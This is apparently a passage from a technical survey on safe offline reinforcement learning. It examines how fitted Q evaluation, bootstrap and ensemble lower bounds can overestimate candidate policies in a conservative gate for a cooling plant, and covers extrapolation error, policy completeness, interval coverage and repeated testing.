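The pseudocode for Conservative DQN requires far less computation because it evaluates only the new candidate and reuses the figures from earlier episodes. The table shows the number of FQE runs for M = 5 and b = 100, the value of b that Hao and colleagues use in a small grid problem.

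| What the gate evaluates | Runs in episode k | Total over 300 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| All policies, bootstrap | 101k | 4.6 million |
| Candidate only, bootstrap | 101 | 30,300 |
| All policies, ensemble | 5k | 226,000 |
| Candidate only, ensemble | 5 | 1,500 |

Kostrikov and Nachum train each network for one million steps, which takes about 17 minutes at an assumed speed of 1,000 steps per second. A bootstrap test of one candidate, with about 100 networks, would therefore take 28 hours on one machine. A cooling plant that tests a candidate every night would need several machines in parallel, and re-evaluating all policies on day 300 would take almost a year of machine time. Training an ensemble of five networks would take less than an hour and a half.

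Reusing old lower bounds is sound as long as the plant does not change, because a valid lower bound for a fixed policy stays valid. However, it leaves the learner with less budget, because the gate never raises an old bound when better data arrive.

An implementation could save more computation by reusing the networks. Today's candidate usually differs little from yesterday's, so training can continue from yesterday's evaluator and needs far fewer steps. The networks in an ensemble still have to see different data, or their disagreement will no longer reflect the limits of the record. Lee and colleagues ensure this by drawing a random yes or no for each of their five agents at every new transition and storing the results in the shared replay memory. Each agent then trains only on the transitions marked yes for it. The same method would let five evaluators continue from day to day, although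 each network may carry over some errors from evaluating yesterday's candidate.

Hao and colleagues reduce the bootstrap's computation in a different way. For each resample, they first pick a small subset of the episodes, for example 30 out of 900, and then draw 900 episodes with replacement from that subset, so the regression processes only 30 distinct episodes. They report large savings in a tabular problem, where the amount of computation depends on the number of distinct episodes. There would be no savings for a neural network that trains for a fixed number of steps regardless of the data. The method could even double the computation, because it runs FQE on each subset as well as on each resample.

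### What remains of the guarantee

COPTIMIST's theorem has two parts, the conservative condition and the regret bound. Daoudi and colleagues prove neither for the deep-learning recipe, and the argument for COPTIMIST does not apply to it.

The recipe has no proven lower bound for a finite amount of data. The bootstrap reaches its intended error rate only as the data grow without limit, and only under conditions that a neural network may not meet. Daoudi and colleagues acknowledge that the ensemble has no theoretical confidence interval.

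The recipe also does not account for repeated testing. COPTIMIST divides the permitted error among episodes, whereas Conservative DQN uses the same δ each time. With δ = 0.1, each bound has a 5% chance of being too high even if the bootstrap works perfectly, so about 15 of 300 bounds will be too high. Keeping the total risk at 5% across 300 tests by dividing it equally would require a quantile that only one re-estimate in 6,000 exceeds, and so at least 6,000 resamples per test.

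Like COPTIMIST, the recipe tests each candidate on the same data used to produce it, but it has no union bound to account for the search over candidates. An operator could hold back some episodes for the evaluator, as High-Confidence Policy Improvement does, but both networks would then have less data.

The regret bound also no longer applies, because it relies on proposing the policy with the highest upper bound, and DQN and SAC do not choose their candidates this way. A learner that never finds a good policy could keep running the baseline forever, building up the budget and occasionally using it on another bad candidate.

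For any learning agent, passing the test still implies that the conservative condition holds if the sum of the estimates in the gate's record is no higher than the sum of the true values. Individual estimates can therefore be too high, as long as others are low enough to compensate. Errors would often offset each other this way if they were independent across episodes. But successive candidates resemble each other and their evaluators train on nearly the same data, so if the gate overrates one policy, it will probably overrate the next.

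## Why value estimates from neural networks go wrong

The gate often overestimates a candidate policy's value because of an untried action. The network's estimate for that action is a guess, and fitted Q evaluation (FQE) carries it back through the episode to the first state.

### Actions missing from the data

Suppose a day in the cooling plant has four steps, and pump speed is the only setting. The baseline has always run the pumps at 40% to 60% of full speed. In that range the reward falls linearly from 30 at 40% to 20 at 60%, and the average day earns 100. A candidate runs the pumps at 50% for three steps and at 10% for the last. At 10% too little water flows, the chillers trip, and restarting them uses up most of the savings, so the last step actually earns 5.

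The record contains no such step. A regression that continues the straight line predicts a reward of 45, and FQE works backwards from there:

| Step | Regression target at 50% speed | Candidate's estimated value from here on | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25 | 45 | 5 |
| 3 | 25 + 45 | 70 | 30 |
| 2 | 25 + 70 | 95 | 55 |
| 1 | 25 + 95 | 120 | 80 |

The candidate is worth 80 but gets an estimate of 120. The regression fits every recorded target perfectly, so the training error does not reveal the overestimate. More days of baseline data would make the line between 40% and 60% more precise but leave the error of 40 unchanged. A candidate that ran the pumps at 10% all day would get an estimate of 180, but it would earn only 20 if the chillers tripped at every step.

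This is *extrapolation error*. A neural network does not have to extrapolate in a straight line, so its estimate may also be too low. Importance sampling would give this candidate a value of zero, which at least cannot let a bad policy through. The data can also lack states that a candidate would reach, because a candidate that uses only familiar settings may combine them in a way that heats the building more than the baseline ever did. Voloshin and colleagues note that operators often cannot verify whether their data cover everything a candidate would do.

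### What the network can represent

Even broad data do not guarantee a good estimate, because the estimate also depends on which functions the network can represent. *Realizability* means that the network can represent the candidate's true Q-function. FQE requires more than realizability because each regression gets its targets from the previous estimate, which is never exactly right. The network must also be able to represent the targets that a wrong estimate produces.

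Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Off-Policy Fitted Q-Evaluation with Differentiable Function Approximators*, call the stronger requirement *policy completeness*. For every function f that the network can represent, it must also be able to represent

(Pf)(s, a) = E[r + Σ π(a′|s′) · f(s′, a′)]

where the sum runs over the candidate's possible next actions a′. This calculation, which turns a value at the next state into a value at the present one, is a *backup*. Policy completeness implies realizability, but the reverse is not true.

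Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, studied evaluators that compute Q as a weighted sum of d features, which are numbers that describe the state and action. They assumed that such a sum can represent the Q-function of every policy and that the data cover every direction in the feature space equally well. Under these assumptions, ordinary regression needs only a modest amount of data for a one-step problem. But they prove that for some H-step problems, any algorithm needs on the order of (d/2)^H samples to estimate a policy's value with useful accuracy.

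For d = 8, each step in their construction has four ordinary states, which appear in the data, and one special state, which doesn't. The candidate starts in the special state and stays there. The features force the estimate for the special state to equal half the sum of the estimates for the four ordinary ones, so if those four are equal, it is twice as large. The rewards give the true values the same ratio, which satisfies realizability.

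Suppose the estimates for the four ordinary states at the last step are each 0.001 too high. The estimate for the special state is then 0.002 too high. At the step before, one of the two actions leads from every ordinary state to the special state, so the four targets for that action are also 0.002 too high, and the special state's estimate at that step is 0.004 too high. After ten steps the error has grown to about 1. In this problem the true value is either 0 or 1, depending on whether the average reward at the last step is zero or about 0.001. Telling those two averages apart takes around a million samples, or about a trillion if the problem has twenty steps.

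The class of functions in Wang and colleagues' example is not complete. If it were, the regression could raise the special state's estimate by the same 0.002 as the others, and the error would not double. Wang and colleagues also point out that backward linear regression gives an unbiased estimate in their example, but its variance grows exponentially with the horizon, so the estimate may be far too high or far too low.

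The example is a worst case and doesn't show that FQE must fail in a cooling plant, but it does show that a large network and varied data don't guarantee a good estimate. Besides completeness, the other condition Wang and colleagues give for avoiding this failure is that the candidate policy stays close to the data. Their bound on the squared error includes a product of one factor per step, each measuring how far the candidate's next features depart from the recorded ones. If that factor is 1.1 at each of 288 steps, the product is about 10¹².

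A bigger network makes realizability more likely but not necessarily completeness, because the network must also be able to represent the backup of every function it adds. Steier writes that completeness can rarely be checked in practice. For linear models, he recommends collecting data with a random policy and testing whether errors on held-out data grow with the horizon. No operator would run a chiller plant at random, and if the test used the baseline's own data, it would miss the error in the pump example, where every prediction fits the data.

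Zhang and colleagues prove that, when completeness does hold, the error of FQE shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of episodes, for any smooth class of functions that meets their conditions. Mismatch between the candidate and the data matters only as far as functions in a related class can detect it. But the bound is loose over long episodes. With 288 steps and rewards between 0 and 1, a policy's value cannot exceed 288, and the main term of the bound is still about 128 after 1,000 episodes, even for a candidate that behaves exactly like the record. The proof also requires a unique best setting of the parameters, but an ordinary neural network has many, since swapping two hidden units leaves its output unchanged.

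### How small errors add up

Suppose each backup adds a bias of 0.1. With a discount factor of 0.99, the estimate contains today's bias, 0.99 times the bias from the next step, and so on:

0.1 · (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10

Without discounting, a bias of 0.1 per backup adds 28.8 to the value estimate over 288 backups. A baseline worth 100 a day earns about 0.35 per step, so the bias is 29% of its reward. To keep the error below the 10 units that α = 0.1 allows, the bias would have to stay below 0.035 per step.

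A bias of this size will not be noticeable in the training loss. If the targets vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1, the mean squared error is about 1, and a bias of 0.1 raises it by only 0.01. Random errors partly cancel over a long episode, but a network tends to make the same mistake in similar states. Consecutive readings in a plant are very similar, so the network's errors can add up.

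Methods that learn a model of the environment have a similar problem, because each prediction starts from the previous predicted state. Voloshin and colleagues found that such models could be among the least accurate direct methods, particularly when the states were images. Their hardest test was Enduro, an Atari driving game with episodes of 1,000 steps. No direct method, including FQE, convincingly beat a plain average of the recorded returns, which ignores the candidate policy.

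### Training without knowing the answer

Programs that train an evaluator usually compute the regression targets with a second copy of the network, called the *target network*. If one network supplied both predictions and targets, every update would also move the targets, and the estimates could diverge. The copy changes only slowly or at intervals, which makes training more stable but slower. In the version of FQE that repeats one regression over all transitions, information about later rewards moves back one step each time the copy is updated.

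The estimate therefore depends on when training stops. With a constant reward, a discount factor of 0.99 and estimates that start at zero, the evaluator reaches 63% of the true value after 100 complete backups and 95% after 300. An operator who stops at 100 gets an estimate 37% too low, for a reason unrelated to the candidate. Waiting for the estimate to settle may not work either. Voloshin and colleagues report that FQE and similar methods typically fail to converge with neural networks, so the user has to set a stopping threshold.

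Regularization, which penalises extreme weights or predictions, can limit wild extrapolation, but a strong penalty also distorts estimates that the data support. *Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) added a penalty to FQE and scored 20 policies in each of several simulated control tasks. The penalised estimates correlated better with the policies' actual returns, though the correlation would be the same if every estimate were 50 too high.

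Value estimates also depend on how fit is measured. FQE normally minimises squared error, so extreme observations influence it heavily. *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) compared this with a method that estimates the quantiles of the return and computes the mean from them. In 400 trials on a toy problem whose rewards had infinite variance, all the quantile-based estimates fell between −0.2 and 0.2, while a notable share of the squared-error estimates fell outside that range. Rewards in a plant are bounded, so the difference there should be smaller.

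In supervised learning, engineers settle such choices by testing on held-out examples with known answers. In off-policy evaluation, the answer would be the candidate's true value, which nobody knows. Held-out transitions are a poor substitute because the network produces part of each target. A small error on them shows that the network's estimates are consistent with each other on recorded actions, as they were in the pump example.

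Published results can hide this difficulty. *HOPE* (2023), a study of evaluation methods for education and healthcare, ran FQE with four stopping thresholds and reported the one with the smallest average error or the best ranking. This is generous to a competing method in a benchmark, but the operator of a gate must choose a threshold before using it in a live system, and that threshold may not be the most accurate one.

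### Why new policies look too good

Overestimation can arise even when each estimate is right on average. Suppose two actions are both worth 10, and the network independently estimates each at 8 or 12 with equal probability. The higher of the two estimates is 12 in three cases out of four, so it averages 11. DQN's training target includes this kind of maximum, and the excess feeds into the estimates for earlier states.

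FQE has no maximum in its target, since it uses the candidate's own actions. But the candidate comes from a learner that searches for high values, so it finds actions that its network overrates. In the pump example, the learner would favour a speed of 10% because its own network had continued the same straight line. A separate evaluator does not provide an independent check if it trains on the same record and generalises in the same way. *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) deliberately gave FQE the same data and type of update as the learners it evaluated, to measure how much a second evaluation helps under those conditions, which also apply to the gate.

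Value estimates become less accurate as the new policy differs more from the one that collected the data. Exploration requires such differences, because the learner gains little new information by repeating what the old policy did. Voloshin and colleagues started with short episodes and similar policies, and found that lengthening the episodes made the estimates 10 times less accurate, while a comparable increase in the difference between the policies made them 100 times less accurate.

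The gate adds its own selection effect. Suppose every candidate policy is worth 80, and the evaluator's estimate is 20 too high half the time and 20 too low otherwise. If the gate requires an estimate of at least 90, only the policies estimated at 100 run. The evaluator is unbiased across all candidates, but its estimate is 20 too high for every policy that runs on the plant.

### The cost of an error in each direction

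If the baseline is worth 100, α = 0.1, and a candidate is worth 60 but has a pessimistic estimate of 95, then each day the candidate runs, the recorded budget grows by 5 while the real budget shrinks by 30. After ten days, the real budget has fallen by 300, but the recorded budget has risen by 50, so the gate is more permissive than before.

The ten new trajectories should expose the error, since they show what the candidate's actions actually do. The new data helps if the gate re-estimates earlier policies, as the general recipe does, but Conservative DQN keeps the old estimates, so the false gain stays in the sum. An operator could also compare the rewards received with the estimates. One bad day may be chance, but a ten-day average of 60 instead of 95 would be hard to explain that way.

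An estimate that is too low blocks a good policy. If a candidate is worth 110 and the gate estimates its value at 40, the baseline has to run for five days before the budget covers the difference. The baseline's trajectories don't contain the candidate's unfamiliar actions, so the extra data may not raise the estimate. Neural networks can also output impossible values, such as −200 when rewards can't be negative. With that estimate, the wait would be 29 days. Raising negative estimates to zero is safe in this case and shortens the wait to nine days.

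Overestimates are therefore more likely to be corrected than underestimates. When an overrated policy runs, the resulting data show its faults, but only after the plant has been exposed to them. An underrated policy is kept off the plant, so the data that would correct its estimate are never collected unless the budget allows a trial. In their more complex tasks, Daoudi and colleagues found that the gate needed its tightening factor α_r because even the pessimistic estimates could be too high.

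### Corrections through reweighting

Two families of estimators try to repair these faults with importance weights. *Marginalized importance sampling* avoids the long product of weights that made trajectory-based estimates so variable. It weights each recorded step by a single ratio,

w(s, a) = d_π(s, a) / d_data(s, a)

where d is how often a state and action occur under the candidate or in the data. The candidate's value is then the weighted average of the recorded rewards, scaled up to the length of an episode. In the earlier example with slow and fast pumps, assume that the pump speed does not affect later states. The ratio is then 1.8 for every slow step and 0.2 for every fast one, and the second moment stays at 1.64 instead of reaching 10⁶² over a day.

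Nobody knows these ratios, so they have to be estimated. The DICE methods, as *Autoregressive Dynamics Models for Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (2021) describes them, do this by solving a saddle-point problem, in which one function minimises an objective while another maximises it. Zhang and colleagues consider such problems harder to solve than least-squares regression. One related approach doesn't require completeness, but it needs function classes that contain both the true Q-function and the true ratio. Voloshin and colleagues found an earlier ratio-based method highly competitive on long episodes with few states. On images it could fall behind other direct methods, because it needs a measure of similarity between states and a good one was hard to choose. Ratios don't help with the pumps at 10%, where the denominator is zero.

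*Doubly robust* estimators start from a direct estimate, such as the one from FQE, and use importance weights to correct it. For a single trajectory the estimate is

V̂(s₁) + Σ ρ_t · [r_t + V̂(s_{t+1}) − Q̂(s_t, a_t)]

Here Q̂ is the direct estimate, V̂ is its average over the candidate's actions, and ρ_t is the product of the importance weights up to step t. The bracket measures how far the direct estimate was off at that step. Researchers call the method doubly robust because the brackets average zero if Q̂ is right, and the correction removes the bias if only the weights are right.

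It doesn't correct the estimate in the pump example, which stays at 120. The bracket is zero for the first three steps, since 25 + 95 − 120 = 0 at the first and the next two work out the same way. The weight is zero for the last step because the candidate would never choose any of the recorded speeds.

Long episodes also bring back the variance of the weights. Voloshin and colleagues found that doubly robust methods could be less accurate, sometimes much less, than the direct estimates they were meant to correct. This happened when policies differed greatly, when the environment was random, and when episodes were long and the behaviour policy was unknown. The doubly robust methods did better when data was plentiful or the model was badly misspecified. Le and colleagues found that FQE and the doubly robust methods performed about equally on a small grid, but FQE was much more accurate in a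 simulated car race.

### The main comparisons of estimators

Voloshin and colleagues repeated each experiment ten times and computed each candidate's true value from 10,000 runs. They then counted how often each estimator came within 10% of the best one for that experiment. These are the leading methods:

| Estimator | Share of experiments near the top |
|---|---|
| MAGIC, which blends FQE with a doubly robust correction | 30.0% |
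| FQE | 23.7% |
| Ratio-based method for long horizons | 19.0% |
| MAGIC with a multi-step version of FQE | 17.3% |
| Multi-step version of FQE | 15.0% |
| Weighted per-step importance sampling | 4.7% |

FQE did particularly well with little data, which supports its use in a gate. But ranking near the top only means coming close to the best available estimate, and in Enduro all of the estimates were poor. The experiments also used only finite sets of actions. Voloshin and colleagues expected perhaps only FQE, among the direct methods, to adapt reasonably well to real-valued actions, such as the settings of a chiller plant.

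Fu, Norouzi and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation*, built DOPE, a benchmark for such problems that mostly uses simulated robots. Each task comes with recorded data and between 10 and 96 policies, whose true values they computed from at least 1,000 episodes each. In the favourable half of the benchmark, the data have broad coverage and the policies were trained on those same data. In the other half, the data come from sources such as human demonstrations or random behaviour, and the policies come from separate training runs. Several tasks in the favourable half have 200,000 recorded transitions. A plant that takes a reading every five minutes would need almost two years to collect that many.

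For some tasks, the candidates are 11 snapshots from one SAC training run. *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) aimed to use a more diverse set, with two learning algorithms, three parameter settings and four levels of added noise. Successive snapshots of one learner are quite realistic for judging a gate. The fixed data are less realistic, because a real gate would gain data from every policy it admits.

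Other studies from the same period show that neural estimators could be unreliable on similar tasks. *Supervised Off-Policy Ranking* (2021) compared its method with established ones on 12 tasks. Each established method had a negative rank correlation on at least one task, meaning it tended to rank worse policies above better ones. *NeoRL* (2021), a benchmark designed to resemble real applications, used FQE to choose among trained policies. FQE's ranking was worse than random in five of nine tasks, and the policy it ranked first scored below the average candidate in all nine.

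### Ranking policies and knowing their value

Most of these benchmarks also measure how well an estimator chooses among policies. Fu and colleagues report the absolute error of the estimates, their rank correlation with the true values, and the regret, which is how much worse the chosen policy is than the best one available. An engineer choosing the best of ten policies needs an estimator with low regret, but the gate compares a sum of values with a fixed number, so the values themselves must be accurate. If an evaluator overestimates every policy's value by exactly 50, it ranks the policies perfectly, but a gate with a floor of 90 will pass any policy worth at least 40.

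*Offline RL for Adaptive Policy Retrieval in Prior Authorization* (2026) evaluated four learned policies for a retrieval task in health-insurance approvals. Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) correctly favoured a policy that earned a positive return when run, but estimated its value at −0.17. For another policy, FQE estimated a value of −2.22 and weighted importance sampling estimated −0.055 from the same data. The two methods also ranked different policies first, although the paper describes their rankings as consistent with the results of running the policies.

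The most accurate estimators have changed since Daoudi and colleagues chose FQE. *Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments* (2025) describes the energy-based transition model, a learned model of the environment, as the state of the art on DOPE, well ahead of earlier methods. By contrast, learned models performed poorly in Voloshin and colleagues' experiments. *STITCH-OPE* (2025) uses a diffusion model, the type of network used in many image generators, to assemble trajectories for a new policy from pieces of recorded ones. Both papers still use FQE, doubly robust estimators and importance sampling as baselines, and both test on simulated control tasks.

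It is hard to tell from progress on these benchmarks how much safer a gate would be. *Trajectory World Models* divides its errors by the difference in value between the best and worst policies in the set. If true values range from 0 to 300, a normalised error of 0.05 is 15 units, but an operator with a baseline of 100 and α = 0.1 is willing to lose only 10. Absolute error also counts an estimate that is 15 too high the same as one that is 15 too low.

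Using the same evaluator for both the candidate and the baseline removes part of the problem. If both estimates are 50 too high, the floor becomes 90% of 150, or 135, and a candidate needs a true value of 85 to pass instead of 40. This works for errors that the two policies share, such as a bias in every backup or training that stops too early. It does little about extrapolation, because the record contains the baseline's actions but not the candidate's.

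## When the lower bound fails to hold

The gate measures uncertainty by how much a value estimate varies between resamples of the data, or between the members of an ensemble. An error shared by all of them causes no variation. The gate then subtracts too little from the estimate, and the supposed lower bound may lie well above the true value.

Researchers judge such methods by *interval coverage*, how often an interval contains the true value over many repetitions with fresh data. A 90% interval should contain it nine times in ten and *under-covers* if it does so less often.

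### Resampling readings or whole days

The bootstrap in Conservative DQN draws transitions one at a time from the replay memory, as if each were independent. Suppose the cooling plant has 100 days of data, and the daily totals have a standard deviation of 15 because of day-long events that the state does not record, such as a conference that fills the building. Their mean has a standard error of 15/√100 = 1.5. Resampling whole days gives about this value, because each busy day is either in a resample or missing from it. Resampling single transitions mixes busy and quiet days in every resample, so the differences average out and the standard error appears to be about 0.09, which is 17 times too small.

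Hao and colleagues demonstrated the problem in Cliff Walking, a small grid world where the agent must reach a goal without stepping off a cliff. They ran FQE on many fresh data sets to find the true distribution of its error, then tried to reproduce that distribution by resampling a single data set 10,000 times. The candidate policy was identical to the behaviour policy, so it took no unfamiliar actions. Resampling whole episodes came close to the true distribution, but resampling individual transitions gave one that was "highly irregular and incorrect".

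They conclude that resampling whole episodes is necessary. One toy problem is weak evidence for such a general rule, and Kostrikov and Nachum, whose algorithm resamples transitions, came close to the intended coverage in another grid world once they had enough episodes. Hao and colleagues derive a variance formula that suggests why the two results can differ. It contains no products of errors from different steps of an episode. If the state records everything that matters, the error at one step does not help predict the error at the next, so resampling transitions may do little harm when data are plentiful.

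A chiller plant's state almost certainly leaves something out, so resampling whole days is safer. This only requires storing the day's number with each transition. Days are still not fully independent, because a heat wave can last a week. Resampling blocks of several days would account for that but leave fewer units to draw from.

### How often the intervals contained the true value

Hao and colleagues also measured the coverage of 90% intervals in a version of Cliff Walking with random moves. When they resampled whole episodes, coverage approached 90% as the number of episodes grew. The intervals were almost as narrow as the best possible, and much narrower than those from an importance-sampling bound with a proven guarantee. With only ten episodes, coverage fell below 90%, and the researchers advise using the method with more than 50.

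Kostrikov and Nachum found the same pattern in Frozen Lake, where an agent crosses slippery ice to reach a goal. Across 200 data sets, coverage was far too low with fewer than 50 episodes. Small samples miss rare events, and resampling cannot add them. If something goes wrong on one day in twenty, ten days of data will contain no such day 60% of the time, and fifty days will contain none 8% of the time. With a single transition, all resamples are identical and the interval shrinks to a point.

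Kostrikov and Nachum widen the intervals by adding two copies of every transition to the data, one with a higher reward and one with a lower reward. In Frozen Lake, changing the rewards by a quarter of their standard deviation brought coverage slightly above the intended level, even with few episodes. A quarter may not be enough in other environments. They give an amount that they say would always be enough, but with a discount factor of 0.99 it is about 122 times the largest possible reward, which would make the intervals useless.

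The evidence is weaker for neural networks. Kostrikov and Nachum computed 95% intervals for three simulated robots. With ten trajectories, the intervals from the plain bootstrap varied widely and often missed the true value, especially for Reacher, a jointed arm that has to touch a target. Adding noise to the rewards improved coverage but sometimes widened the intervals. Kostrikov and Nachum ran each setting only five times, too few to measure a 95% coverage rate. Hao and colleagues used a neural network in a simulator of sepsis treatment and plotted confidence regions for pairs of policies at 100, 300 and 500 episodes. The plots look reasonable but do not establish a coverage rate either.

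The coverage rates reported in these experiments count intervals that miss the true value on either side, but only those entirely above it are dangerous for a gate. The experiments were also easier than a live gate's task, because the behaviour policy was usually a noisier version of the candidate, so the data included most of what the candidate would do. A live gate often has to test a candidate that does something the baseline never did.

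### Narrow intervals around a wrong value

In the pump example from the previous section, FQE fitted a straight line to rewards recorded at speeds of 40% to 60%, extended it to an untried speed of 10%, and put the candidate's value at 120 instead of 80. All the recorded rewards lie exactly on that line, so every resample gives the same line and the same estimate, and the bootstrap lower bound is also 120.

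Suppose instead that each reward varies randomly with a standard deviation of 2, and that the record has 100 days with speeds spread evenly over the range. The re-estimates now differ a little, so the bootstrap subtracts about 3, but the error is still 40.

This case breaks a condition in Kostrikov and Nachum's proof, which requires every state and action that the candidate can reach to occur in the data with at least some minimum probability. They note that problems with continuous states or actions almost never meet this condition. The bootstrap works only if the estimate changes smoothly as the data change. When an action is missing from the data, the estimate depends on the network's starting weights and on how it generalises, so the estimate can jump if the action then occurs even once.

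Weight decay, a penalty on large network weights, makes such jumps smaller. Without it, some intervals for the simulated robots were so inaccurate that they fell outside the plotted range. But the penalty pulls the estimates for rare actions towards a default value, which smooths them. Kostrikov and Nachum prove that the bootstrap then gives correct intervals for the smoothed value, which may differ from the candidate's true value. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, intervals from a heavily regularised model of the environment missed the true value.

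Zhang and colleagues extend the theory of episode resampling from linear functions to smooth functions, including some neural networks. They prove that coverage reaches the intended level as the number of episodes goes to infinity, if policy completeness holds. Their error bound for finite data applies only above a minimum number of episodes, which depends on a constant they cannot determine without further assumptions about the network. An operator therefore cannot tell whether 100 days or 100,000 are enough.

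### Ensembles that agree on a wrong answer

Suppose a candidate policy has a true value of 80, and five networks give estimates that average 110 with a standard deviation of 4. Subtracting five standard deviations lowers the estimate to 90, which is still 10 too high and just enough to pass a floor of 90. To get down to 80, the gate would have to subtract 7.5 standard deviations. If the standard deviation were only 1, it would have to subtract 30. The networks may agree closely because they all learned the same mistake from the same gap in the data.

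The tightening factor α_r can help here because it does not depend on disagreement. In this example, a reserve of 10 per episode would exactly cover the remaining error, but not a slightly larger bias.

Ensembles can also understate ordinary random error. If each estimator trains on a random half of the trajectories, the spread of simple averages across the halves matches the standard error of the full average. If each trains on 80%, the subsets overlap so much that the spread is only half as large as it should be. Five members also give only a rough measure of spread, since even with independent, normally distributed errors, the measured standard deviation will be less than half the true one in about 13% of tests. Starting the networks from different random weights adds some variation, but the amount doesn't reflect how much data there is.

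In early experiments, Kostrikov and Nachum found that ensembles gave poor confidence intervals when every member trained on the whole data set. Daoudi and colleagues train each member on a random subset, which is closer to a proper bootstrap. But the baseline's data include no days with a pump speed of 10%, so none of the subsets do either.

### Two hundred tests and one sum

If each bound has a 2.5% chance of being too high, about five will be too high over 200 episodes. The gate's decision can still be correct, because the gate compares only the sum of the bounds with the floor. If each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5, the gate subtracts 9.8 from each estimate, or 1,960 from the sum of all 200.

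| Errors in the 200 estimates | Standard deviation of the total error | Chance that the total error exceeds 1,960 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 71 | Practically zero |
| Correlation of 0.5 between any two | 709 | 0.3% |
| Identical | 1,000 | 2.5% |
| Independent, plus a shared bias of 12 | 71 | Practically certain |

If the errors are independent, most of the risk comes at the start. The sum has a 2.5% chance of failing after one estimate and a 0.3% chance after two, and the chance that it fails at any point in the 200 episodes is below 3%. A shared bias is more serious than repeated testing, because it adds to the total at the same rate as the margin does.

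In the sepsis simulator, Hao and colleagues compared the errors of two policies evaluated on the same data, and the estimated correlation fell as the policies became less alike. This suggests that the errors of successive candidates from one learner are highly correlated. The method also offers a better way to bound the sum. For each resample, the program can evaluate all the policies and add up their values. The spread of those totals reflects the correlations, so the gate can subtract a single margin from the sum. The general recipe re-evaluates every earlier policy anyway, so this would need no extra runs of FQE. Conservative DQN can't do this because it keeps only a single figure for each earlier policy.

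The table leaves out the gate's own selection effect, which favours overestimated policies and so adds to any shared bias.

### Data that depend on earlier decisions

The proofs for episode resampling assume that the episodes are independent. Hao and colleagues note that the episodes can come from several behaviour policies, because the method doesn't require knowing which policy produced which episode. But a live loop breaks the independence assumption, as it does for COPTIMIST.

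Suppose a new pump setting yields 8 or 12 with equal probability, for a true average of 10. The learner tries it for one day and uses it for a second day only if the first yields 12. If the first day yields 8, the recorded average stays at 8. If it yields 12, the two-day average is 10 or 12, with a mean of 11. The expected estimate is therefore 9.5, although each single result is unbiased.

Here the estimate is too low, which is the safe direction. It will be too high if the operator retests a rejected candidate each night on the growing data set and runs it as soon as it passes, because this selects a night when the estimate is unusually favourable. With 200 independent tests and a 2.5% error rate per test, at least one false pass would be almost certain. Tests on successive nights share most of their data, so the real risk is lower, but it still rises with every test.

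Conservative DQN adds another dependence because the learner and the evaluator use the same replay memory. Suppose the learner chooses the policy with the highest estimate from 100 equally good policies, and each estimate has an independent error of standard deviation 5. The chosen policy's estimate will be 12.5 too high on average, but the bootstrap subtracts only 9.8. The bootstrap misses this error because it resamples the data while keeping the candidate fixed, even though the learner would have proposed a different candidate with different data. Retraining the learner on every resample would account for this error, but it would add a full training run to each of the hundred or so evaluations in a test.

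### When the plant changes

Resampling also treats old and new days as equally good evidence. Suppose 90 days of data put a candidate's value at 104, and then the chiller it relies on deteriorates, lowering the candidate's value to 70. After ten more days, an equally weighted estimate is still 0.9 · 104 + 0.1 · 70 = 100.6. It takes 63 days from the deterioration for the estimate to fall to 90. The bootstrap does not detect the change, because it draws from the same mixture of old and new days.

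If the evaluator used only the last 30 days, the estimate would fall below 90 in 13 days. But 30 episodes are fewer than Hao and colleagues recommend for the bootstrap, and they are less likely to include the unusual weather that a candidate must handle. Seasons cause a similar problem even if no equipment fails, because resampling a summer's data never produces a winter day.

### Holding back data and spreading the risk

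Holding back some episodes for testing, as High-Confidence Policy Improvement does, works with any neural network. The held-back episodes must come from the same conditions as future ones, and they become less useful when reused, as in Daedalus2. They also do not help with running the pumps at 10% speed, because the baseline never used that speed on the held-back days either.

To correct for repeated testing, an operator could use a union bound like the one in Daoudi and colleagues' proof for COPTIMIST, which makes each episode's share of the error probability inversely proportional to the square of the episode number. If the total is 5% and there is one candidate per episode, the test in episode 200 is allowed an error probability of about 1 in 1.3 million. The correction does not require independent tests, but every bound must be valid at its own tiny error rate. A bootstrap would need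 over a million resamples for that test, and a few hundred days of data provide very little information about such rare errors. The correction is easier to apply to formulas such as COPTIMIST's, as long as the bound is valid for adaptively chosen data.

### Intervals from other estimators

Daoudi and colleagues name a few evaluation methods with proven confidence intervals, including CoinDICE, which belongs to the ratio-based family described in the previous section, and the non-asymptotic bounds of Feng and colleagues, which hold for a finite amount of data. According to Hao and colleagues, these methods compute an interval by solving an optimisation problem to find the lowest and highest values compatible with the data.

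CoinDICE assumes that transitions are independent, so it doesn't fit steps from the same day or policies chosen adaptively. When it uses neural networks, training may stop before finding the true extremes, which may make the interval too narrow.

The bounds of Feng and colleagues suit adaptive data better. They allow earlier policies to be chosen in any way, as long as each reward and next state depend on the current state and action in the same way throughout. They also require the true Q-function to belong to a class of smooth functions that the operator specifies beforehand. The guarantee fails if this class is too small, and the interval becomes wide if it is very large. The guarantee also applies only to a candidate fixed in advance, so choosing and testing a policy on the same data remains a problem.

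Conformal prediction instead measures prediction errors on held-out cases and forms an interval wide enough to have contained the required share of those cases. The basic version assumes that new cases resemble the held-out ones. For off-policy evaluation, researchers give more weight to the cases that the candidate would be more likely to produce. Mandyam, Meng and colleagues (2025) describe in *PERRY* how earlier work applied this weighting to one-step problems and then to longer ones, where the weights were hard to compute for continuous states. Their method, CP-Gen, pools trajectories with similar starting states and adds simulated trajectories from a generative model, which may be a neural network.

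CP-Gen estimates a policy's value from a given starting state by simulating the policy and adding a band for the difference between real and simulated returns. This band is proven to usually contain the difference for a single new pair of trajectories, but a gate needs the average difference, which can lie outside it. If the real plant earns the same as the simulation on 98% of days and 100 less on the other 2%, the average difference is −2, but a 95% band contains only zero.

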